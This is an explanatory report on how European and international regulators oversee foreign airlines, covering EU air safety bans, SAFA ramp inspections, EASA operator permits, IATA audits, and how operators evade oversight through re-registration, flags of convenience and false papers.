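The Russian bans are the most open to suspicion of a political motive. Sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut off its access to leased aircraft and their foreign airworthiness certificates. The EU had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines, so the listing had little effect on flights. The Commission insisted in 2022 that the listing was not another sanction, and it does have a sound safety reason, because flying without valid airworthiness certificates would be a serious breach for an airline from any country. Marta Kos, a member of the Commission, has also denied any political motive in Armenia's case.

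The procedure makes some kinds of interference difficult. Experts from 27 countries with different commercial and diplomatic interests vote on each change, and the airlines can see the evidence against them. The Commission also publishes its reasons in far more detail than the FAA does, including the deficiencies it found at Air Express Algeria. According to the Commission, 75 per cent of Europeans trust the EU to update the list without political or economic influence, although most of them cannot check whether it does.

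Decisions not to impose a ban are harder to examine. In May 2026 the Commission briefed the committee about safety in Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan, South Sudan and Uzbekistan, none of which is under a general ban, but its regulation contains no findings about them. By the end of 2024, ICAO had never audited South Sudan. The Commission may have good reasons for leaving these countries off the list, such as satisfactory inspections or few flights to Europe. But it doesn't publish its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it spares some countries for diplomatic or commercial ones.

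## How are individual foreign airlines and aircraft checked?

Most countries whose airlines fly to Europe are not under a general ban, so European authorities also check foreign airlines individually. Inspectors examine foreign aircraft at the gate under SAFA, the European ramp inspection programme. EASA separately decides whether a foreign airline may fly to Europe commercially.

### How inspectors choose an aircraft

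European civil aviation authorities launched SAFA in 1996 to complement ICAO's audits of governments with inspections of aircraft, according to EASA's *Ramp Inspection Manual* (2022). An EU directive made the inspections compulsory for member states in 2004.

For airlines that come often, EASA gives most participating countries an annual target. It first calculates each airline's exposure:

Traffic exposure = landings in all participating EASA states ÷ number of those states with more than 50 landings

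EASA sets a target number of inspections for each airline with an exposure above 250 and divides them among the countries. For example, an airline with 1,800 landings a year and more than 50 in each of six countries has an exposure of 300. The target also depends on EASA's confidence in the airline and its national authority. For airlines below the threshold, each country is given only a total number of inspections to carry out and chooses which airlines to inspect.

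Countries outside this target system can use a simpler formula:

Minimum inspections = regular airlines + 0.2 × occasional airlines + (landings ÷ 2,000)

An airline counts as regular if it has landed in the country at least 50 times in the past year. A regular airline that landed 2,000 times adds two inspections to the minimum, or one per thousand landings. Ramp inspections therefore cover only a small share of landings, and their value depends heavily on picking the right aircraft.

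Inspectors can deviate from the plan when they suspect a problem. OPSGROUP's *Rules revised SAFA ramp checks for suspect aircraft* lists reasons such as reports of poor maintenance, abnormal manoeuvres in flight, and earlier deficiencies that the airline may not have corrected. A whistle-blower's tip or a pilot's declaration of a fuel emergency can also lead to an inspection.

### What inspectors check at the gate

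Two inspectors normally meet the aircraft once it has parked. One walks around the outside while the other waits to board. Their checklist has 53 items:

- 24 on the flight deck, including the pilots' licences, the manuals, the fuel calculation and the log of technical defects
- 14 in the cabin, such as seat belts, emergency exits and oxygen
- 11 on the outside, such as tyres, engines and leaks
- 3 in the cargo hold
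- 1 for anything else

The walk around the outside of the aircraft should take 10 to 15 minutes for a narrow-body jet and 20 to 25 for a wide-body. The whole inspection should fit into the planned stop unless the inspectors find a problem, and they should leave the crew 8 to 10 minutes to prepare for departure. If time is short, they concentrate on the items that matter most for safety, so they check a mass and balance calculation before a noise certificate. In 2025, they checked an average of 44 items per inspection.

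Inspectors generally judge non-European airlines by ICAO's standards rather than stricter EU rules. They also consider the particular flight. A missing portable light, for example, counts against a foreign airline only if the aircraft is flying at night.

### From a faulty light to a grounded aircraft

Inspectors sort their findings into three categories.

| Category | Influence on safety | Example | Action |
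|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | The light that shows whether a cargo door is locked does not work | Inform the captain |
| 2 | Significant | The airline has apparently not noticed or monitored a significant defect | Also inform the airline and its national authority, and ask the airline for a correction |
| 3 | Major | The crew has not secured the cargo properly | Also act before the aircraft leaves |

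For a category 3 finding, inspectors can restrict the flight, for instance to a lower altitude if the oxygen system is faulty. They can also require a correction before departure. Under EASA's manual, they should ground the aircraft only if the crew or airline refuses or seriously obstructs the inspection, refuses to correct the problem, or ignores a restriction. The inspecting country can also impose an immediate operating ban.

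A finding's category can change while the aircraft is at the gate. If a pilot is not carrying a licence but the inspectors receive a copy before departure, the finding is category 1. Otherwise, it is category 3 and she may not fly.

The follow-up is more lenient. An inspecting country may close a finding once the airline promises to correct the problem, without proof that it has done so. If the airline never answers satisfactorily, the country can close the case as "no response", usually after a year. The airline's national authority normally doesn't have to reply, although inspectors should ask it to act when the authority itself is at fault, as with an incomplete medical certificate. Not requiring a reply is a missed opportunity, because a repeated finding may be as much a sign of problems at the authority as at the airline.

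### Turning findings into a ratio

Airlines that inspectors visit more often will tend to have more findings. ICAO's *Ratio of Findings per Inspection* adjusts for this:

Ratio = (findings ÷ inspections) × 100

EASA's *2025 output of the EU RAMP Inspection Programme* (2026) reports that 48 countries carried out 10,683 inspections and made 9,844 findings, or about 92 per 100 inspections. Of the findings, 4,754 were category 1, 3,048 were category 2 and 2,042 were category 3.

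This simple ratio ignores how serious the findings are. Suppose inspectors check two airlines 20 times each:

| | Findings | Ratio, all findings | Ratio, category 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline A | 18, all category 1 | 90 | 0 |
| Airline B | 10, all category 3 | 50 | 50 |

Airline B has the better overall ratio, although it had ten major problems and Airline A had none. EASA keeps its own ratio for each airline. In an EASA poll of users of its inspection database, one respondent asked for "clearer weighting by the finding category". A finding still counts against an airline after the airline has corrected the problem. It stops counting only if the inspecting country accepts that the finding was a mistake.

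Chance also affects the ratio. The 2025 inspections covered 1,229 operators, with an average of about nine inspections and eight findings each. If findings occurred at random, an operator with exactly average standards and nine inspections would have between 3 and 14 findings in 95 per cent of years, giving a ratio between 33 and 156. A single year's ratio is therefore weak evidence of an airline's standards unless inspectors have checked it many times.

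Comparing large groups avoids this problem. Besides SAFA, the European programme includes inspections that one European country carries out on another's airlines.

| Commercial flights, 2025 | SAFA inspections | Inspections of European airlines by other European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 5,333 | 4,909 |
| Findings per 100 inspections | 97 | 93 |
| Category 3 findings per 100 inspections | 21.6 | 17.5 |

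The SAFA group had about a quarter more major findings per inspection, a small difference compared with the gaps in accident rates between world regions. One likely reason is that the bans and permits already keep many of the weakest airlines out of Europe. Inspectors also hold European airlines to EU rules, so the groups face different standards, and the SAFA group includes some European airlines that non-European countries inspected.

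Another reason may be that many findings have little to do with crashes. The largest group of category 3 findings (459) concerned the general condition of the cabin, and 103 of these were for faulty brakes on service carts. Other findings were more worrying, such as 146 cases in which the airline had not done required maintenance or had not followed the instructions for it.

### What a check on the ground cannot see

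Inspectors carry a torch and a mirror. They may not open panels, except to trace a leak with the crew's help, and they should not record defects that an airline could not be expected to notice in a normal pre-flight check. They will usually miss a crack inside the wing or a worn part deep in an engine.

Inspectors can read the maintenance log but can rarely tell whether a mechanic did the work. In 2025 they reported only two cases in which an airline had logged maintenance that nobody had carried out. The number is probably low because such fraud is hard to detect at the gate, not because it is rare.

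A valid licence also doesn't show how well a pilot would handle an engine failure, or whether the airline gives its crews enough training and rest. An airline can send its newest aircraft and best crews to Europe and use the others at home. Good inspection results are therefore better evidence about its flights to Europe than about its domestic ones.

### The permit a foreign airline needs

EASA's third-country operator authorisation is meant to cover what inspectors miss. Under Regulation 452/2014, airlines from outside the EU need this safety permit for commercial flights to the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, but not for flights that only cross European airspace. The permit replaced separate national schemes.

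The airline submits an application form, and EASA evaluates the airline against ICAO's standards and the rules for using European airspace. The depth of the evaluation depends on EASA's confidence in the airline and on the available safety data, including ramp inspections, ICAO's audits and other recognised information. If confidence is high, EASA only reviews questionnaires and supporting documents. Otherwise, it may invite the airline to a technical meeting in Cologne or audit it at its headquarters. The airline must resolve any findings before EASA can issue the authorisation.

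EASA's authorisation specifies what the airline may do in Europe, and an online register shows which aircraft it may use. To sell tickets on a particular route, the airline also needs traffic rights. Each member state grants these itself, but can grant them only to airlines that have EASA's authorisation.

EASA keeps monitoring the airline and can limit, suspend or revoke the authorisation. A limitation lets the airline continue part of its operation, while a suspension stops its commercial flights to Europe until EASA lifts it. EASA suspended the Indian charter company VSR Ventures after one of its Learjets veered off a runway in Mumbai in September 2023 (Satghare, 2026, *European Union Aviation Safety Agency suspends TCO authorisation for VSR Ventures*). In November 2024, EASA lifted a suspension of Pakistan International Airlines.

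EASA had issued almost 600 authorisations to operators from 90 countries by the end of the transition period in 2016, according to AviTrader. EASA's *Authorised Third Country Operators* (2025), a list dated 20 October 2025, has 44 pages with about 17 operators on each, or roughly 750 in total. Many are business-jet and air-ambulance companies, so the number of scheduled airlines is much smaller. The list leaves out refused applicants, so outsiders can't tell how often EASA's assessment keeps an airline out of Europe.

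An operator can also make an urgent humanitarian or air-ambulance flight without waiting for EASA to finish its evaluation of the operator, if it notifies EASA and the countries concerned agree. This exception can save a patient's life, but it also lets an airline fly before anyone in Europe has properly checked it. The October 2025 list shows one such operator, Air Express Algeria, which EASA refused an authorisation two months later.

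### How one check leads to another

Regulators share information across ramp inspections, authorisations and bans. Poor inspection results can prompt EASA to look more closely at an airline, and EASA's concerns can lead the Commission to ban it. EASA also gives inspectors a list of priorities that includes newly authorised airlines and all airlines from countries with weak oversight. In 2025 the Commission told member states to prioritise ramp inspections of Armenian airlines, all of which were already banned. Inspectors might still see their aircraft on private flights or in European countries outside the EU.

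Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe, can warn authorities before an aircraft arrives. FlightGlobal described an early service that alerted countries when an airline or aircraft on a list of safety risks planned to enter European airspace. The authorities could then restrict the flight, or inspect or ground the aircraft after it landed. By July 2018 Eurocontrol was automatically checking flights against EASA's authorisations, and the system alerted air traffic controllers, according to OPSGROUP's *Unsafe aircraft not welcome in Europe* (2018). Under EASA's manual, such an alert may justify an unplanned inspection.

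The alerts depend on what an operator writes in its flight plan. A private flight needs no authorisation, so an airline may avoid an alert if it treats a commercial flight as private, as Air Express Algeria did with its medical evacuations. To catch such cases, inspectors can look for signs of a paying customer, for example by asking to see a ticket.

EASA's refusal to authorise an airline can lead to a ban, as it did for Air Tanzania, Tanzania's national airline. The airline had no European routes but planned to start some, Travel Tomorrow reported, so it applied to EASA for an authorisation. EASA refused because of safety concerns. On 13 December 2024 the Commission banned the airline because of the same concerns, according to CAPA's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List and adds Air Tanzania*, and offered to help the Tanzanian authorities improve the airline's safety.

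The permit requirement let EASA stop Air Tanzania before it carried its first passengers to Europe. Ramp inspections alone would have done little, because inspectors in Europe have few chances to see the aircraft of an airline that doesn't fly there. The case also extended to Tanzania's aviation authority, and by June 2026 the European Commission had banned every airline certified in Tanzania.

### The American equivalent

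The United States splits the same task between two agencies. A foreign airline needs economic authority from the Department of Transportation, usually a permit or an exemption. Under Part 129 of the federal aviation regulations, it also needs operations specifications from the FAA, which set out the aircraft, airports and types of operation allowed. The FAA can amend or suspend these specifications, and its inspectors also examine foreign aircraft on the ramp. But the FAA relies mainly on the airline's home authority, and uses its own country ratings to judge whether that authority is good enough. EASA puts more weight on assessing each airline. It can therefore refuse one airline without penalising others from the same country, but it has to assess hundreds of operators.

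### The industry's own audit

IATA runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). Auditors visit an airline and examine its management, flight operations, maintenance, cabin crew and ground handling, among other areas. IATA requires its members to pass, and other airlines can volunteer. Airlines that pass join a public register and must renew the audit, traditionally every two years. IATA can remove an airline from the register but cannot stop it from flying.

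According to IATA's safety report, registered airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, and all other airlines had 2.55. Given 51 accidents worldwide and an overall rate of 1.32 per million flights, these rates imply about 30 accidents in 30 million flights by registered airlines and 21 in 8 million by the others. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for the other airlines' rate is 1.5 to 4.5 times the registered airlines' rate.

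But this does not show that the audit prevented any accidents. Airlines with good safety management are more likely to apply and to pass, so they might have had a low accident rate without the audit. Like IATA members, registered airlines may also differ from others in size, routes and aircraft, and may come from countries with stronger authorities.

The type of aircraft alone could account for a good part of the gap. Suppose turboprops made 5 per cent of registered airlines' flights and 30 per cent of the others', that both groups had the worldwide five-year accident rates for jets (0.98) and turboprops (3.70), and that the audit had no effect at all:

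Registered: 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 3.70 = 1.12

Others: 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 3.70 = 1.80

The other airlines would still have 1.6 times as many accidents per flight. These shares are invented, but they show how a useless audit could appear to work.

The audit may well have some effect, because it covers training and management that a ramp inspector never sees, and an airline has to fix the problems auditors find to stay on the register. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare airlines that joined with similar airlines that did not, from several years before the first audit to several years after it. The comparison would have to begin before an airline started preparing for the audit, because an airline that improved in order to pass would already look safer by the time it was audited.

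## How do operators avoid strict oversight?

An airline can sometimes choose which authority supervises it. It can register its aircraft in another country, get its operator certificate from another authority, or fly for an airline that already has a certificate. These moves can be legal, and airlines often make them for ordinary financial reasons. But they also let an operator that has lost its certificate in one country start again in another.

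### How leasing splits responsibility for an aircraft

Under Article 17 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft has the nationality of the country where it is registered. Article 18 allows only one valid registration at a time, though an owner may move an aircraft from one register to another.

If an airline owns its jets, the State of Registry and the State of the Operator are usually the same country. Leasing can separate them, because the company that owns the jet may want it registered where the courts would help it recover the jet from an airline that stops paying. Such arrangements were already common when Stewart described them in *Lease, Charter and Interchange of Aircraft* (1981), and ICAO's *Manual on the implementation of Article 83 bis* (2017) calls them legitimate.

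The disadvantage is that the State of Registry answers for the condition of an aircraft that its inspectors rarely see. An Irish inspector who wants to examine an Irish-registered jet based in Nairobi has to travel to Kenya. ICAO's Assembly therefore adopted Article 83 bis in 1980. It lets the State of Registry transfer its duties under four articles of the treaty to the State of the Operator:

- Article 12, making the aircraft obey the rules of flight
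- Article 30, licensing its radio equipment
- Article 31, certifying its airworthiness
- Article 32(a), licensing its crew

The jet stays on the Irish register, so its owner keeps the protection of Irish law. This often makes leases possible in countries where leasing companies would otherwise hesitate to do business, according to *Aircraft Repossession Under Leasing Arrangements Pursuant to Article 83bis Chicago Convention*. Ireland is no longer responsible for the duties it has transferred. India, where the jet lands, has to accept the transfer only if it has ratified Article 83 bis and knows of the agreement. The article came into force in 1997, and 166 states had joined by October 2015, according to ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2015).

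A transfer improves safety only if the receiving country can carry out the duties. If Ireland passed its duties to a country without airworthiness inspectors, no competent authority would be checking the jet. ICAO (2026) therefore expects the State of Registry to keep monitoring the other country's oversight.

### How an operator starts again elsewhere

Many documented cases of evasion involve cargo airlines. *Stemming destabilizing arms transfers*, a 2008 study by Griffiths and Bromley for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traced what happened to carriers that UN investigators and others had linked to arms trafficking. Suppose a similar airline with three old freighters loses its certificate because inspectors found serious faults. It has several ways to keep flying, and officials have a chance to stop it at each one.

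1. *Move the aircraft to another register.* A new company, perhaps with the same owner, applies in a country that asks few questions. The new registry should demand proof that the old one has removed the aircraft, ask why it left and inspect it. If it only collects a fee, the aircraft passes.
2. *Get a certificate far from the real base.* The certificate should come from the country of the airline's principal place of business, which an official can check by visiting the office. In 2007 the European Commission found that holders of Moldovan certificates had their main business outside Moldova. Companies based in places such as the United Arab Emirates and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were flying many unsafe Moldovan-registered Antonovs.
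3. *Change the name.* A new name separates the airline from its inspection record if authorities file their records by name. The manufacturer's serial number stays the same, so an inspector who searches by it can find the aircraft's history. An Ilyushin 76 that crashed near Khartoum in June 2008 had flown for at least three other operators since 2001.
4. *Fly under another airline's certificate.* Three Ilyushin 76s belonging to the Kazakh carrier GST Aero flew under the call sign of Buraq Air, a Libyan airline. The authority that supervises the host airline can refuse such an arrangement. ICAO requires that authority to keep "effective and continuous control" over everything the airline flies under its certificate.

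Flight-plan alerts and ramp inspections are the last chance to catch the aircraft, but they work only in countries that use them. An operator that flies only between countries with weak authorities may never face a rigorous inspection.

### Open registries and flags of convenience

An open registry accepts aircraft whose owners or operators have little connection with the country. Bermuda, Aruba, the Cayman Islands and San Marino are well-known examples, and the FAA places all four in Category 1. UN experts quoted by Griffiths and Bromley used the harsher term "flags of convenience" for the registers of Sierra Leone, Equatorial Guinea and São Tomé and Príncipe. Freight companies had based their aircraft in Africa's Great Lakes region but registered them in these countries because the authorities there barely enforced their aviation laws or had none.

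Both kinds of registry accept foreign ownership, but they differ in whether a competent inspector examines the aircraft and whether an authority will ground it if it fails. The registry can employ the inspector itself or agree in writing that the State of the Operator will do the inspection. Both kinds earn fees from each aircraft, which gives them a reason to be lenient. A registry that serves large leasing companies probably has a stronger reason to be careful, because its clients need certificates that banks, insurers and other countries will accept.

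Flags of convenience may account for many accidents, but the evidence is weak. In 2007 Harold Demuren, then head of Nigeria's aviation authority, told the Wall Street Journal that, by his estimate, aircraft and operators that switch nationality to avoid oversight accounted for around half of Africa's accidents. A proper count would have to trace each crashed aircraft's registration history, and those histories are often false or incomplete.

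### Did European bans close carriers or move them?

Griffiths and Bromley began with the airlines named in EU air safety regulations between March 2006 and June 2008, and added three that Serbia had shut down after an EU inspection visit. They left out Indonesian airlines and airlines that carried only passengers. Reports on arms trafficking had named 80 of the remaining 172.

Trafficking reports named all 13 carriers that the EU had banned individually, 56 per cent of those whose own authorities had acted after an EU visit, and 40 per cent of those under country-wide bans. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because for some airlines the trafficking report was the only sign that they carried cargo. Griffiths and Bromley also stress that being named does not prove that an airline trafficked arms.

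By October 2008, 53 of the 80 named carriers had lost their certificates or gone into liquidation, and another 4 were flying under restrictions. Of the other 23, only 4 had grown. The study calls this a profound effect, but the figures probably overstate it, because up to 15 companies may have stopped flying before the EU listed them. If all 15 were among the 53, EU action closed at most 38.

A comparison group would help show how many of those closures the EU caused. The EU had taken no action against 106 of the 186 cargo carriers named in trafficking reports, but Griffiths and Bromley don't give a closure rate for these 106. Small cargo airlines often fail anyway, and if half of the 106 had also closed, most of the apparent effect would disappear.

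Some of the owners and aircraft simply moved.

| Carrier | What happened to it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| GST Aero, Kazakhstan | EU ban in March 2006 | Its aircraft went to East Wing Aviation in December 2006 |
| Aerocom, Moldova | Lost its certificate after EU inspections in 2004 | Its aircraft flew under Jet Line International's certificate until that was withdrawn too |
| British Gulf International, Kyrgyzstan | EU ban on all Kyrgyz airlines | It registered in São Tomé and Príncipe in 2007 |
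| Phoenix Aviation, Kyrgyzstan | Lost its certificate | It split in two, and one successor flew only passenger charters, from Sharjah |
| DAS Air Cargo | EU ban | It closed |

GST Aero is the clearest case of a company that closed only on paper. Kazakhstan told the UN that it had ceased activities by 30 November 2006. In May 2007, UN investigators learned of an Antonov 12 in Chad that still had GST Aero's markings and registration number, although East Wing had been operating it since December 2006. The investigators believed the aircraft was unloading arms and ammunition.

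The study counts certificates, so it shows that bans closed companies but not how many aircraft they grounded. In its data, a carrier whose aircraft all moved to a new company looks the same as one that scrapped its fleet. Tracking each aircraft by serial number for a few years before and after the ban would distinguish the two outcomes.

Still, moving is costly, and formally closing a company has some value even if it has already stopped flying. Some banned companies no longer flew, but their call-sign codes were still on ICAO's list, and another operator could have used those codes to get permission to land in Africa. Older sanctions achieved less. Of 14 companies with aircraft on the UN's asset-freeze list for Liberia, only 3 stopped operating.

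An EU ban protects travellers in Europe even if the aircraft goes elsewhere, but the risk then falls on people in the countries where it still flies. The EU can extend its bans when operators change registers, and São Tomé's airlines are now under a general EU ban too. But a new lenient registry can open faster than the EU updates its list, so bans alone probably can't keep up with a determined operator.

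### Russia's double registrations

Russia's government gave its own airlines a lenient register. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU ordered European companies to end their aircraft leases with Russian airlines (AIN, *ICAO Calls on Russia to Cease Dual Aircraft Registration*, 2022). Russia then let its airlines register the leased aircraft in Russia while they were still registered abroad. AVweb's *ICAO Tells Russia To Stop Registering Foreign-Owned Airliners* puts the number at about 450, most of them registered in Bermuda, and HSToday puts it at close to 500.

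Bermuda had transferred part of its supervision of these aircraft to Russia under Article 83 bis. In March 2022 it suspended their certificates of airworthiness because it could no longer be confident that they were safe. Russia also asked Bermuda to remove the aircraft from its register, but Bermuda refused because under its law only the owner can request this. Bermuda, a Category 1 registry, acted as it should have, but it had depended on Russia's cooperation to know the aircraft's condition.

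ICAO (2022) wrote to its members that only the country of lawful registration can issue or validate an aircraft's airworthiness certificate and its crew's licences. The documents Russia issued for the jets were therefore not valid abroad. On 15 June 2022, ICAO confirmed a significant safety concern against Russia. A week later, according to ICAO (2023), its Council considered a complaint from 19 member countries that accused Russia of breaching four articles on registration and aircraft documents.

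The Council called on Russia to stop. It asked ICAO's secretary general to report continuing violations to all member states and referred the matter to that autumn's Assembly. ICAO can do little more than this without a formal dispute between states.

In April 2022 the FAA moved Russia to Category 2. Its announcement gave no specific reasons, so the double registrations are a likely but unconfirmed cause. O'Connor notes in *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating* that no airline was flying scheduled services between Russia and the United States, so the downgrade had no immediate effect on flights.

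China may have put more practical pressure on Russia than the United States did, because Russian airlines could still fly to China. AVweb suggests that Russia wanted the aircraft off Bermuda's register because China would not admit double-registered ones. Such refusals limit where an aircraft can go, but no foreign authority can stop it from flying within Russia.

The dispute continued in October 2026, when Russia argued in a paper to ICAO's Legal Committee that unilateral coercive measures in aviation are incompatible with the Chicago Convention. Burkina Faso, Iran, Nicaragua and North Korea supported the paper.

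### False and expired registrations

Iranian airlines cannot buy or lease airliners through normal channels because of Western sanctions, so some aircraft reach them under misleading papers. In January 2025 a little-known company called UDAAN Aviation offered to start a national airline for Madagascar. It said it had five used Boeing 777s in China and needed registration certificates to fly them to a maintenance company in Nairobi, according to Nation's *How Kenya got caught up in Iran smuggled planes scandal*. Madagascar's aviation authority issued three-month provisional registrations.

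The five jets' registrations expired in mid-April, but crews flew the planes from Siem Reap in Cambodia to Iran on 15 July. ch-aviation's *Iran imports five B777s via purported Malagasy start-up* reports that Madagascar's authority alleged someone had changed the expiry date on the certificates to 12 July. If both dates are right, even the altered certificates had expired three days before the flight, and a careful check of the documents in Cambodia should have stopped it.

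Madagascar dismissed its transport minister, who had reportedly approved the registrations without consulting the president or prime minister, according to ch-aviation's *Madagascar sacks transport minister over Iran scandal*. Pyadushkin's *Madagascar Probe Of Boeing 777s Smuggled Into Iran Leads To Arrests* reports that an anti-corruption unit detained 22 people. A trial has since opened. These punishments may deter officials elsewhere, but Iran kept the aircraft, and its aviation authority called the purchase legal.

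An operator can also fly an aircraft under an invented registration. San Marino's aviation authority warned ICAO about two MD-83 jets flying with San Marino marks, although neither had ever been on its register (CAA San Marino, *Safety Critical Information*). The authority identified their flights on public tracking websites. Such tracking fails if the aircraft transmits a false identity that nobody recognises as false. *Mystery Flight From Rome to Tehran* (Cenciotti, 2026) reports that an unidentified business jet flew from Rome to Tehran on 3 November 2026 under an apparently fictitious identity.

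An aircraft with an invalid registration can still be safe. In January 2026 the FAA cancelled every certificate it had issued to Southern Aircraft Consultancy, a company that held aircraft in trust for other owners. According to Kammerer's *FAA orders surrender of aircraft registration certificates*, the FAA found that the company had broken the rule that registered owners must be American. Poland's Civil Aviation Authority listed 803 affected aircraft and noted that the decision did not arise from any safety concern. Still, the case shows that a strong authority can have hundreds of invalid entries on its register.

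ICAO has done little about false registrations beyond improving the paperwork. Article 21 of the Convention requires each state to tell other states, on request, who owns an aircraft on its register. In March 2022 ICAO's Council approved a model certificate of deregistration, which helps a new registry recognise a genuine certificate from the previous one. The Legal Committee dropped Article 21 from its work programme in June 2024 because it expected no further work, according to ICAO's *Work Programme of the Organization in the Legal Field* (2025). The five Boeings flew to Iran 13 months later, but none of the papers listed for the committee's October 2026 meeting has false registration in its title.

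The model certificate would not have stopped the Boeings, because their Malagasy registrations had been genuine before they expired. An up-to-date international database searchable by serial number would have shown the expiry at once. Even without one, Cambodia could have checked the registrations with Madagascar. A database would be less useful against a registry that knowingly enters false information, and other countries would still have to decide whether to trust that registry's certificates.

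## What has help to weak authorities achieved?

Bans and downgrades give a government a reason to repair its aviation authority, but a small country may not have the people to do it. ICAO, EASA and the FAA also train inspectors, help draft laws and send experts to countries with weak oversight. Most of the African countries that ICAO recently helped and then audited raised their scores. But outsiders cannot inspect airlines and make them correct faults on a government's behalf, and Africa as a whole still lags far behind the rest of the world in this work.

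### The fixed cost of an inspectorate

An authority needs most of the same specialists whether it supervises a few airlines or many. Suppose it needs ten people before it can supervise any airline: specialists in flight operations, airworthiness, cabin safety, dangerous goods and licensing, plus a lawyer and managers. Suppose also that it needs one more inspector for each airline, and that each employee costs $60,000 a year in pay, training and travel.

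| | Country with 3 airlines | Country with 50 airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 13 | 60 |
| Annual cost | $780,000 | $3.6 million |
| Staff per airline | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Cost per airline | $260,000 | $72,000 |

If every airline makes 5,000 flights a year, oversight costs $52 per flight in the small country and $14.40 in the large one. The figures are invented, but small countries pay more per flight whenever part of the cost does not depend on the number of airlines.

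A donor could pay the difference, but the specialists would still have too little to do. If it takes three weeks a year to check how an airline handles dangerous goods, the small country's three airlines give its specialist nine weeks of work. She spends the rest of the year on jobs she knows less well and gets little practice in her own. And if the only cabin safety inspector leaves for an airline, nobody can do her work until the authority has trained a successor, and the training will make that successor more attractive to airlines too.

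One thing weak authorities lack is legal power. Curaçao's authority began work in October 2010 but had no clear formal legal basis until the government published a decree in June 2026, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao Aviation Authority Finally Gets Legal Basis*. A foreign expert can draft such a decree in a few weeks, but only the country's government can adopt it. Donors also cannot stop a minister from overruling an inspector.

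### How the help works

Projects under No Country Left Behind, ICAO's campaign to help countries meet its standards, are often small. ICAO's 2025 programme for Africa used $133,031 from the campaign for 27 courses, workshops and missions in six countries, or about $5,000 per activity. These concerned security, such as passenger screening, rather than aircraft safety.

ICAO has a separate regional safety programme for Africa and the Indian Ocean, called the AFI Plan. Teams from ICAO's regional offices help authorities, in person or online, to correct the faults that auditors found and prepare for the next audit. Another project helps the weakest authorities, such as those of Somalia and South Sudan, set up the basics of an oversight system. ICAO also runs inspector courses at African training centres.

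The AFI Plan had $217,005 available for 2025, according to ICAO's *Progress Report on the Implementation of the 2025 AFI Plans Work Programme* (2025). That would pay fewer than four of the employees in the example above, although the figure probably excludes the salaries of ICAO's regional staff. A separate training fund had $538,600. None of the listed activities pays the salaries of national inspectors, so the programme does little about pay, the main reason they leave.

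The EU helps some of the countries whose airlines it bans. EASA runs technical assistance projects there and reports on them to the committee that votes on the bans, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1317* (2026), a Norwegian summary of the June 2026 update. The Commission also asks member states to answer requests for help directly. In Africa, an EU project aims to strengthen regional oversight bodies, improve regulations and their enforcement, and collect safety data. The effect of such projects in a banned country is hard to judge because the ban also pushes the government to reform.

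The United States offers courses for government inspectors and sends experts to countries that have failed its assessments or might fail them, as it did in Mexico. The FAA's advice is useful because it can tell an authority exactly which problems would keep it out of Category 1, but the FAA later grades work that its own experts helped prepare.

### Targets and results in Africa

ICAO missed most of the AFI Plan's measurable targets for 2025.

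| Target for 2025 | Result by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Train 48 government inspectors | 9 trained |
| Resolve the significant safety concerns in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Not resolved |
| Raise the audit scores of at least four states to 75 per cent | Senegal reached 88 per cent; Congo (Brazzaville) and Mauritius fell to 54 and 56 |
| Certify at least five international airports | One certified |
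| Hold six training courses | Four held |

The previous programme came closer to its training target. In 2024 ICAO trained 34 of a planned 48 inspectors, according to its *Implementation Status of 2023/24 AFI Plan Programme Activities* (2025). It delayed a course on personnel licensing for lack of money. Yet the separate training fund ended 2025 with $353,665 unspent, about two-thirds of what it had available, so a shortage of money was not the only obstacle.

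Audit scores look better in states that received help. ICAO's *Follow up actions on the Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) reports improvement in all seven assisted states with new results. Nigeria, which ICAO also helped, received a new score in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

| Assisted state | Earlier score (%) | New score (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
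| Senegal | 63.3 | 84.9 | +21.6 |
| Nigeria | 70.1 | 91.4 | +21.3 |
| Guinea | 24.7 | 42.0 | +17.3 |
| Namibia | 57.4 | 72.6 | +15.2 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 79.8 | 93.9 | +14.1 |
| Zambia | 60.0 | 72.9 | +12.9 |
| Botswana | 80.1 | 85.8 | +5.7 |
| Benin | 60.7 | 62.9 | +2.2 |

ICAO attributes the first seven increases to its assistance, but it has not compared these states with similar ones that received none. Eight of the ten assisted states improved, while scores fell in Congo and Mauritius. In ICAO's worldwide comparison of successive audits, 50 of the 89 scores that changed had risen. If each assisted state had the same chance of improving as in that comparison, eight or more of the ten would still improve about one time in nine. The eight improved by an average of 14 points, compared with 21 for the states that improved worldwide.

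Nigeria's new score came from a validation mission, which checks reported corrections and is therefore more likely to raise a score than a full audit. Congo's score fell in a full audit. South Africa's score also rose, from 91.2 to a preliminary 95.1 per cent, although ICAO did not list it as an assisted state. The help probably contributed to some of the gains, especially in very weak states such as Guinea, but these figures cannot show how much.

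### Laws improve more easily than enforcement

Africa's average score was 62.2 per cent in 2025, according to *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026) by the African Civil Aviation Commission, an African Union agency. The world average was 69 per cent. Most of Africa's shortfall is in a few of ICAO's critical elements.

| Critical element | Africa, 2025 (%) | World, end of 2024 (%) | Gap (points) |
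|---|---|---|---|
| Primary legislation | 76.7 | 78.3 | 1.6 |
| Qualified personnel | 59.4 | 63.2 | 3.8 |
| Surveillance | 48.0 | 63.1 | 15.1 |
| Resolution of safety issues | 37.7 | 57.1 | 19.4 |

African countries have laws almost as complete as those elsewhere, but they are much worse at inspecting airlines after certification and making them correct faults. The two sets of figures are from different years, and the world average includes African states, but neither problem could explain such a large difference between laws and enforcement.

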